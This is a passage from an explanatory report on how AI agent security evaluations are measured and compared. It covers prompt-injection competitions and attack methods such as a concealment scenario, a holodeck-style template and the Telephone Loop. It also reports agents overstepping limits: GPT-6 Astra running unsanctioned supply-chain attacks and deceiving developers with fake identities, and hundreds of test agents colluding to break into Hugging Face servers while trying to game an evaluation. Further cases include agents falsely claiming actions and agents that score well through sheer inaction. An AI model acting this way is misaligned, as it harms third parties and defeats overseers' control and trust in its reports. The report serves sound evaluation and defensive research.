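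But to make a claim about office jobs, the testers again have to treat the variants as the units, not the runs. Both models worked on the same ten variants, so the testers can subtract one model's rate from the other's within each variant and analyse the ten differences. The mean difference is still 12 points, with a standard deviation of about 43 points and a standard error of about 13.5 points, so t is about 0.89 and p is about 0.40. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −18 to 42 points, so model B could easily be the more vulnerable on jobs of this kind.

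Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because the two models often fail the same tasks, and it is not what weakened this result. If the testers had used the variants as units but ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been about 17 points.

On these ten variants alone, the agent did worse with model A by 12 points, give or take about 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point gap across similar office jobs, the testers would need about 100 variants, assuming the gap varied as much from variant to variant as it did here.

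### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, had more tasks and far more attackers than the invented test. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

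The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which agents used tools such as email, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A participant writes part of a marketing email in the user's mailbox and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, a judge model also checked whether the agent's reply concealed the action, and an attack had to pass both checks to count as successful.

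Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across 37 scenarios, which exclude four that the organisers had used in a pilot. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

The concealment rule accounts for part of that gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. For Opus 4.5, the concealment figure was about 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. That is about an eighth of Gemini's rate, whereas its success rate was a seventeenth of Gemini's. The one-eighth ratio is more relevant to a firm that would suffer the same loss whether or not the agent concealed the action.

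Several features of the competition make its ranking more credible than most. Participants saw each model under a random false name, so a model's reputation couldn't influence the attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. The ranking stayed largely stable throughout. Every attack was also certain to reach the model, because the organisers placed it in the last part of a conversation they had already written.

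But similar numbers of attackers on each model don't guarantee similar effort. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they could switch between models whenever they liked. A participant who noticed that one of the disguised models was easy to attack could keep attacking it to add to their successes. One person made all 63 successful attacks that used a template in which the agent is told it is inside a simulation like the holodeck in *Star Trek*. Those attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. If that person had spent the fortnight on other models, the table might look somewhat different.

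The organisers reported a success rate of 4.82% for tool-use scenarios, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is calculated as if each attempt were independent, and leaves out uncertainty about which people and scenarios happened to be in the competition.

The models also ran under different settings. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of them but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The only direct evidence of its effect comes from Kimi K2, which later failed on 30% of a fixed set of attacks with reasoning and 35% without it. If reasoning helps Gemini in the same way, the setting doesn't explain Gemini's poor result, but evidence from one model is weak. Three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the eight graphical scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Without those scenarios,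 it would still have ranked last, but by a smaller margin.

Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, so an attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failed attack. If participants were pickier about what they submitted for one model than for another, the rates would differ even if the models were equally vulnerable.

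None of these problems is likely to produce a seventeenfold gap, or even an eightfold one, so there is strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable than Opus 4.5 in this setting. There is only weak evidence of a difference between models with similar rates, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly emphasises that the models "differed sharply" and that these differences didn't consistently follow capability. It concludes that such competitions can help people judge the risks of models they might adopt. Given Dziemian and colleagues' warning about absolute rates, a buyer can use the competition to choose between models but shouldn't expect 0.5% of attacks on a real product to succeed.

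### Attacks tuned on one model

After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two that had not been in the competition. Nearly every model faced the same attacks, which removed most of the unevenness in effort. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%. Gemini no longer came last, because Alibaba's Qwen3 VL failed on 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier on 51%.

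The set was also skewed toward attacks on the most vulnerable models, because it included up to nine successful attacks from each combination of model and scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 for only 44. Each model was therefore tested on a different number of attacks that had already worked on it.

The attack success rate measured for Opus 4.5 depended heavily on where the testers got their attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Of the 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5, at least half succeeded again when the organisers repeated them on that model. The same 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

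Many tests have a less visible form of this problem. A team develops its attacks on a cheap open model, then reports that a commercial model resists them. That result applies only to attackers who reuse attacks from the open model. Attackers who study the target can succeed far more often, as NIST's experiment with a Claude agent showed.

To compare two models fairly, testers can develop attacks separately for each, with the same budget of time, attempts and computing power, and then test every attack on both. They should also report the budget, because AISI found in capability tests that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the measured results, and an automated attacker is also an agent with a budget. Participants in the Arena made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. This difference probably didn't affect the success rates much, because successes grew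 roughly in proportion to attempts. It matters more for the number of scenarios with at least one success, which further attempts can raise but not lower.

### Harnesses and safeguards

A buyer choosing a model usually has to choose a harness too. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each choice separately by running 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as finding a restaurant that suits every guest. An attempt passed only if the agent did the task correctly and took no harmful or prohibited step. Pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, averaged over harnesses, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses, averaged over models.

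This supports the conclusion that the model matters more than the harness on average, but some pairs of models reverse in rank when the harness changes.

| Model | Pass rate in Pi | Pass rate in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4% | 45.6% |

Muse Wonder Full is almost 11 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in Pi but more than 7 points behind it in Claude Code. This swing of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and an evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have reported a clear winner.

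Some harness effects have little to do with the quality of the agent's decisions. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and one of nine in OpenClaw. The study may also be biased, because several of its authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the attempts at 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own. Most importantly, a pass rate on everyday tasks doesn't measure resistance to attack.

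In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared how a single web agent and a team of agents that divided the work responded to attacks, keeping the model, task, tools and browser the same. One attack, the Telephone Loop, uses a web page to find out the agents' roles, then gets them to keep handing the task to each other until the system stops doing useful work. It compromised teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 80% of runs on average. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly resisted the attack and detected it 92% of the time.

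The instructions in the harness also mattered, but more for some models than others. When Malla and Siby added warnings to the prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 8% for one model but only modestly for the others. A firm that uses the warnings therefore couldn't rely on a ranking based on the original prompt.

Model comparisons also depend on the harness when the skill tested is finding security flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, asked models to find flaws in a real codebase, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed prompt and a map of how the code fits together. The better harness raised a severity-weighted count of flaws by 86% for a small open model, Gemma-4-31B, and by 2% for GPT-5.5, narrowing the gap between weak and strong models. Because Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how well models find flaws, we can't assume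 that better harnesses would also narrow gaps in vulnerability.

Smaller details can have similar effects. Bounite and Iklassov found two agents 0.4 points apart under one tool order and 12.6 points apart under another. A claim about a model should therefore rest on results from several harnesses or name the one harness the testers used.

Developers often run separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs before they reach the model or suspicious outputs before they reach the user. The Arena's organisers asked developers to turn these safeguards off, which makes sense for comparing models. Customers, however, get the model together with its safeguards. A model that ranks second without them could rank first with them, and a test that leaves them out cannot show whether it would. The worst comparison would leave safeguards on for one model and off for another, which can happen by accident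 when testers download one model and reach the other through its developer's service.

### When a low rate isn't resistance

An agent can get a low attack success rate without resisting anything. The rate is a product of three shares:

attack success rate = share of runs in which the agent meets the attack × share of those in which it follows the instructions × share of those in which it completes the harmful action

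Only the middle share measures resistance. Suppose that, in the invented test, model A opened the planted message in all 100 runs, while model B opened it in only 36 because it often stopped reading the mailbox early. Model B's 18 failures would then be half of the runs in which it met the attack, compared with 30% for model A. Model B would be more likely to obey an attack it encountered, despite its lower overall failure rate.

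Some attacks also have no way of harming a particular agent. The Telephone Loop never succeeds against a single agent, because there is no other agent to pass the task to. This 0% success rate results from the system's structure, and the same model may fail in most runs when deployed in a team.

Inaction is harder to spot, because an agent that refuses every request, crashes or gives up after the first step gets a perfect score from a test that counts only harmful actions. Much of the apparent success of the warning that Bounite and Iklassov tested came from such inaction. When models are compared, this error tends to favour the less capable one, because it fails more often at everything.

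Testers can correct for this by recording whether the agent finished the user's task in the same run. A result then has four possible outcomes:

| | Agent didn't carry out the attack | Agent carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finished the user's task | Useful and safe in this run | Harm that the user may not notice |
| Agent didn't finish the user's task | Possibly just inactive | Harm, and no work done |

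Two models with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how often they finish the user's task when the attack fails. If one finished the task in 90% of the runs where the attack failed and the other in 20%, there is much less evidence that the second resists attacks.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and American models

Governments also publish comparisons, which people read as buying advice. In September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the agents that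 did so sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

In CAISI's hijacking tests, the agent encounters data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task, so a low score is less likely to mean that the agent was never exposed to one. CAISI used scenarios and attacks from AgentDojo and added its own. It compared the American models with the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The other two did worse, which makes the result more convincing as a claim about all three.

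A ratio of 12 could describe 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and the risk to a firm would be very different in each case. For jailbreaks, NIST gave both rates. Under a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. Anyone who repeats the hijacking result should also look for the two rates behind it.

The safeguards may also have differed. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models ran locally. Only the developers of GPT-5 and Opus 4 can run those models locally, so CAISI must have reached them through a service. If that service filtered anything, part of the gap is due to the filter. But a gap of 12 to 1 is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it may well reflect what customers of each product would experience.

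The larger problem is that people extended the result to Chinese or foreign AI in general, although CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction saying the evaluation confirms that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI later found GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

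The American side of the comparison has the same limit. It included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did well in the Arena, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks in the Arena succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any other model, including DeepSeek V3.1. With a different choice of American models, CAISI might have found a much smaller gap.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. DeepSeek's report on its later V4 model showed it competing with the leading American models, but CAISI found that it performed worse on some benchmarks the report had left out. Those benchmarks tested capability, but a developer could select security tests in the same way. CAISI had committed to its benchmark suite before it saw the results, and anyone comparing models can do the same with little extra effort.

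### AISI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 AISI ran three OpenAI models through a simulated security test, with no attacker involved, to see whether they would go beyond the systems they had permission to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity, were off.

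AISI claims only that "in simulations" Astra conducts unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. It names the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. This awareness could affect the comparison with Sol if Astra notices the simulation more often or reacts differently when it does.

The models also received different messages during the test, because Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A plain "no" might have made Astra's rate much lower, but it wouldn't have changed the other models' rates. When AISI gave clearer instructions that limited the test to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally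 completed an attack on simulated internet targets. This supports the claim that such attacks can happen despite a clear limit, but the 29.2% figure isn't the rate under that limit.

Skill may also explain some of the gap. The figures count completed attacks, so a model that tries to plant malicious code and fails would look better behaved than one that succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, including the use of fake identities to deceive developers.

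OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one of these evaluations, a simulation with 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

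Both results can be correct. AISI gave the models an offensive security job and removed a safeguard, while OpenAI's simulation covered many more tasks, in which serious misbehaviour was rare. Astra may behave better in most work but worse on tasks like AISI's. Anyone calling one of the two models "less aligned" would need to say for which tasks, since a single ranking would hide these differences, which users most need to know.

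### From one model to a family

There is little evidence from successor models that an evaluation result for one model holds for later models in the same family. Claims about families are still attractive because the developer has often released a successor by the time a firm reads an evaluation.

| Earlier model | Later model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: compromised | Claude Sonnet 4.6: mostly resisted | Telephone Loop |
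| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% | Repeated Arena attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% | AISI's supply-chain simulation |

The Gemini comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks had already worked on that model and none came from successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks must have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most about 18% on Gemini 3 Pro. A firm that ruled out Google's models after the competition would have relied on a result that didn't hold for Gemini 3 Pro.

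Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model's family and training determine its robustness more than its capability does. They found only a weak correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This is reasonable evidence that capability alone doesn't determine robustness, though a study of 13 models could easily miss a moderate correlation. The evidence that family matters is weaker. Anthropic had three models in the competition, OpenAI and Amazon had two each, and the other six developers had one each. When a developer has only one model, we can't tell whether a result reflects the family or just that model.

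To see what several members would add, suppose that the models within each of two families differ in their failure rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. If testers measure three models from each family perfectly, the difference between the family averages still has this standard error:

√(10² / 3 + 10² / 3) = about 8 points

With so few models, the 95% interval is about 23 points either way, however many runs each model gets. With only one model from each family, the testers couldn't estimate the 10-point spread among models in the same family.

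This uncertainty applies when "the family" includes untested models, such as next year's. If the claim covers only the three models tested, the testers can average the models' results and leave out the spread between them, but they should then name the three models instead of the family.

A good design would test several members of each family, old and new, large and small, on the same large set of tasks in more than one harness. The analyst could then fit a multilevel model, a statistical model that estimates variation at several levels together. A simple version is:

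log-odds of failure = family + model within family + task + harness + (model × task) + (model × harness)

Using the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), keeps every predicted probability p between 0 and 1. The family term estimates the average difference between families, and the next term estimates how much models within a family differ. The task and harness terms account for some tasks and harnesses being harder for every model. The last two terms capture reversals, such as invented variant 5, which affected only model B, or Muse Wonder Full's drop in Claude Code.

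A buyer learns very little from the developer's name if models within a family differ from each other as much as the family averages do. If they differ much less, the name is useful, and a multilevel model can predict the failure rate of an untested member with an interval that includes the spread within the family. Multilevel models also pull extreme results based on few runs towards the average, so a model is less likely to rank first by luck.

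AISI publishes HiBayES, a framework for this type of analysis, but it can't make up for a lack of models. With two or three members per family, the estimated spread depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, and related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. R1-0528 is an update of R1, so CAISI's three DeepSeek models are not three independent examples of how DeepSeek trains models. In the invented test, models A and B are each the only member of their family, so the testers can't estimate the family difference.

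## Tracing the steps from a failed test to harm in production

When the invented email agent forwards an invoice in a test, nobody loses money, because the outside address belongs to the testers. For the same failure to harm a real firm, six conditions must hold, and different people have the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system has the flaw | The same failure, repeated on the version in use with its real settings | The firm that runs the agent, or the harness's developer |
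| It meets the trigger | Mail logs, browsing records, attacks seen by security companies | The firm, its email provider, security vendors |
| It holds the permission | The agent's access settings | The firm's administrators |
| Safeguards don't stop the action | Records of blocked, approved and completed actions | The firm, and the model's developer for its own filters |
| Nobody reverses it | Recalled payments, restored backups, cancelled passwords | The firm, its bank, its suppliers |
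| Someone loses something | Accounts, insurance claims, a statement from the victim | The victim, insurers, courts |

A laboratory test mostly provides evidence for the first step, and only if the firm runs the agent much as the testers did. Outside researchers usually can't see the later steps.

A claim of harm needs all six steps, but a single missing step rules out harm by that route. An agent that can only read email can't forward an invoice, whatever message it encounters, and an administrator can confirm this from the settings without field data. For the same reason, the unusually broad permissions in *Agents of Chaos* limit what that study can show about other firms.

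### From failures to dollars

The earlier calculation for the invented market gave 4.8 failures per million sessions if one session in 10,000 contains the attack, and 480 if one in 100 does. Those figures already cover the first four steps, since they allow for agents that can't send email and for people who refuse to approve a message. The last two steps turn failures into a loss:

expected loss = failures × share that nobody reverses × average cost of each unreversed failure

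Suppose half the failures are reversed, perhaps because a clerk notices and warns the customer in time, and each of the rest costs $2,000.

| Exposure (invented) | Failures per million sessions | Not reversed | Expected loss per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 | $4,800 |
| 1 session in 100 | 480 | 240 | $480,000 |

The test result is the same in both rows, so it can't show which of them applies.

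An expected loss is also an average that no single firm will experience. At the lower exposure, a firm with 10,000 sessions a year has an expected annual loss of 48 dollars, but it has about a 2.4% chance of losing at least 2,000 dollars and otherwise loses nothing. The firm could learn very little about its exposure from several years without a loss. At the higher exposure, it would expect 2.4 losses a year and have only about a 9% chance of a year without one. A single year without a loss would therefore be fairly good evidence that its exposure is lower, provided that somebody would have noticed a loss.

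Each share in the calculation has to be a share of the failures that got through the previous step. If the people who approve emails catch the clumsy forgeries, the convincing ones remain, and a clerk will probably reverse fewer than half of them. Multiplying a reversal rate from one study by an approval rate from another would therefore underestimate the loss.

### How software security separates the questions

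Security researchers publish far more software vulnerabilities than attackers are known to use. Most published vulnerabilities get a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier and are known as CVEs. Firms use several tools that measure different things to decide which ones to fix first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score, the one people usually quote, depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need a login, and how much data or control they would gain. It does not depend on how many attackers are using the flaw.

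The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model fitted to records of past attacks. Only about 3% of published vulnerabilities ever score above 0.5, according to *CVE Intelligence*, a personal data project (stacyshki, 2026).

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, CISA began publishing it in 2021 and recommends that organisations use it to help decide what to fix first. A CISA notice reposted by Cal Poly (2025) describes a directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix the listed vulnerabilities.

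A vulnerability can therefore have a CVSS score of 9.8, a very low EPSS score and no entry in the catalogue, and all three can be right. Neither the scores nor the catalogue measures harm. Even a catalogue entry shows only that somebody exploited the flaw, not how many victims there were or what they lost.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

The share of published vulnerabilities with known exploitation is small, but it varies a good deal with the count.

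The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited vulnerabilities. Its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* compared CISA's 1,612 entries with the 200,630 vulnerabilities published from 2021 to 2026, a ratio of 0.8%. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that CISA's catalogue contains 0.5% of all published vulnerabilities but leaves out 94% of those with evidence of exploitation. If so, the share of published vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation would be roughly 8% (0.5% / 0.06).

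| What counts as exploited | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in CISA's catalogue (Cyentia) | All published vulnerabilities | 0.5% |
| Entries in CISA's catalogue (Aviatrix) | Vulnerabilities published 2021–2026 | 0.8% |
| First evidence of exploitation in early 2026 (VulnCheck) | Vulnerabilities published in the same half-year | 1.4% |
| Any evidence of exploitation (implied by Cyentia's figures) | All published vulnerabilities | about 8% |

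These ratios have the same weaknesses as the attack success rates discussed earlier. Attackers often start using a vulnerability long after its publication, so many of the 495 that VulnCheck counted were probably published before that half-year. Aviatrix warns of this mismatch in its yearly figures but considers its overall 0.8% sound because both counts cover the same years. That seems too generous, since CISA's catalogue also includes vulnerabilities published before 2021.

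The percentage fell from 1.9% to 1.4% because researchers published many more vulnerabilities while the number exploited soon after publication held steady. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities that reached its list within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%. Those discoveries are presumably mostly recent, and some may yet be exploited. But for now they show how much a count of discovered flaws can differ from a count of attacks.

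### Where the comparison with agents fails

Nobody has the data to conclude from the 1.4% figure that about one in 70 laboratory attacks on agents will turn up in real life, and there are several reasons to expect agents to be different.

A CVE normally applies to particular versions of a program, so a firm can check whether it runs one of them, install the patch and confirm that the attack no longer works. An agent's failure depends on the model, the harness, the permissions and the wording of the message, so there may be no version to look up. The failure may also happen in only some runs, such as three out of ten. Nasr and colleagues showed that blocking one planted message doesn't necessarily block the next.

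Severity is also harder to assign. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. CVSS lets a firm adjust a score to its own environment, but with agents the environment determines nearly all of the impact, so a single published score for "forwards invoices on a stranger's instructions" would mean very little.

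EPSS is trained on a long record of attacks, and no comparable record exists for agents. Exploitation of an agent may also be harder to detect. Malware often leaves traces that security software recognises, but an exploited agent that forwards an invoice does so from its own account with a tool it is allowed to use, so the log looks normal. A catalogue of known exploitation of agents might therefore stay short even if attacks were common.

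For failures without an attacker, such as the blackmail runs or the $2,400 database bill, the useful question is how often ordinary work triggers them, because the concept of exploitation doesn't apply.

The comparison works best for the conventional software inside an agent. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 52 cases of known vulnerabilities in agents' tools and the open-source software those tools depend on. They built inputs and environments that met the conditions for each vulnerability and ran a complete agent task. In 51 cases, the vulnerability had a real effect, such as allowing a file outside the permitted folder to be read.

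They then traced how far each effect travelled. In 32 cases, the model could read it. In 15, it got into the tool's output, but the harness removed or lost it before it reached the model, and in four it never entered the tool's output. An effect that doesn't reach the model can still do damage, since the program has already read the file, but it can't influence what the agent decides to do next.

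The figure of 51 in 52 is strong evidence about what happens after these vulnerabilities are triggered, but it is easy to misuse because it provides no evidence about how often they are triggered. Ji and colleagues state that they do not estimate how likely normal work is to trigger them.

### Scoring agent failures by severity and by loss

The OWASP Foundation, best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, has a project called AIVSS that scores the severity of flaws in agents. It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features such as autonomy and access to tools. That should help two teams describe the same flaw in the same terms. But autonomy and tool access are properties of the system, so a high score is not evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Unit 42's ratings, which followed the attacker's intent, had a similar limit.

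Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. By these definitions, most published agent evaluations are about vulnerability, even those with "risk" in the title.

A more direct approach is to measure what the agent lost. Most tests score each run as pass or fail, so a loss of five dollars counts the same as a loss of 5,000. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) built a simulated set of payment, shopping, travel and other apps, and had a language model play a fraudster who messages the user's agent while posing as, for example, a relative who needs money for surgery. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money without authorisation or gave away sensitive information. They also added up the money lost, and the models compare rather differently on that measure.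 The table shows results for some of the models on the 160 Chinese-language tasks.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | ¥864 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | ¥1,932 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | ¥3,094 |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 look equally vulnerable by the fraudster's success rate, but Kimi lost six times as much money. DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6-Plus also failed about equally often but lost very different amounts. When the fraudster added prompt injection to the conversation, the success rate against Kimi rose from 36.2% to 66.2%, which on its own would suggest a clear deterioration, yet Kimi's average loss fell from ¥864 to ¥577.

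Average losses are less stable than success rates because a few large losses can dominate them. He and colleagues report that the largest losses in a single conversation exceeded ¥40,000. A single ¥40,000 loss adds ¥250 to an average over 160 tasks, which is more than the gap between GLM-5 and DeepSeek-v4, so it would be unwise to conclude that GLM-5 loses more. The sixfold gap between Opus and Kimi is more reliable, though three losses of that size would be enough to produce it.

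The money was also simulated, and the amounts come from scripts in which the fraudster starts with small requests and works up to large ones. Real fraudsters might ask for more, and a real bank might stop the payment. Stolen passwords count towards the success rate but are given no monetary value in the average loss. Scoring by loss improves the laboratory measure of the last step, but it doesn't provide field evidence for it.

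He and colleagues also found that agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 unfounded claims of action, and GPT-6, which had the lowest success rate at 16.9%, made 54. An owner who believes the agent has already reported a fraud may not hurry to call the bank, so the damage may not be reversed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to pass a cybersecurity evaluation without solving its tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

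Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

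The damage is unusually well documented. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and copied some private data to public pages. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached the live product. Their activity had already taken down an internal software service at OpenAI on 4 July.

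Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It revoked the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. These steps reversed the intrusion but could not undo any copying of private files.

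Reports of damage tend to change as investigators learn more. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later also reported the limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues for dated corrections so that readers can see what the companies knew and when. Any description of the damage from this incident should give its source's date, because the statement of 16 July and the report of 26 August describe different losses.

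The independence of the evidence also varies. Wijk and colleagues read over a thousand transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their scope. The details of the damage therefore come mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The two companies' investigations support each other on one important point, because credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

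This incident is much stronger evidence of harm than any simulation, because a real company had to rebuild machines. But it isn't evidence about deployed agents. The main model responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI writes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may well be true, but it is OpenAI's prediction about its own guardrails at the fourth step.

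The attack by 700 agents is also statistically closer to one incident than to 700, because the agents that joined had read each other's messages. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate a rate by dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the table of steps, which relies on the administrator's settings to establish what permissions an agent has. Nobody had given these agents permission to use the internet freely, let alone Hugging Face's servers, but they obtained the access themselves. A capable agent should count as lacking a permission only if it also can't obtain it, and the settings alone don't prove that.

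People also had chances to interrupt the sequence. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

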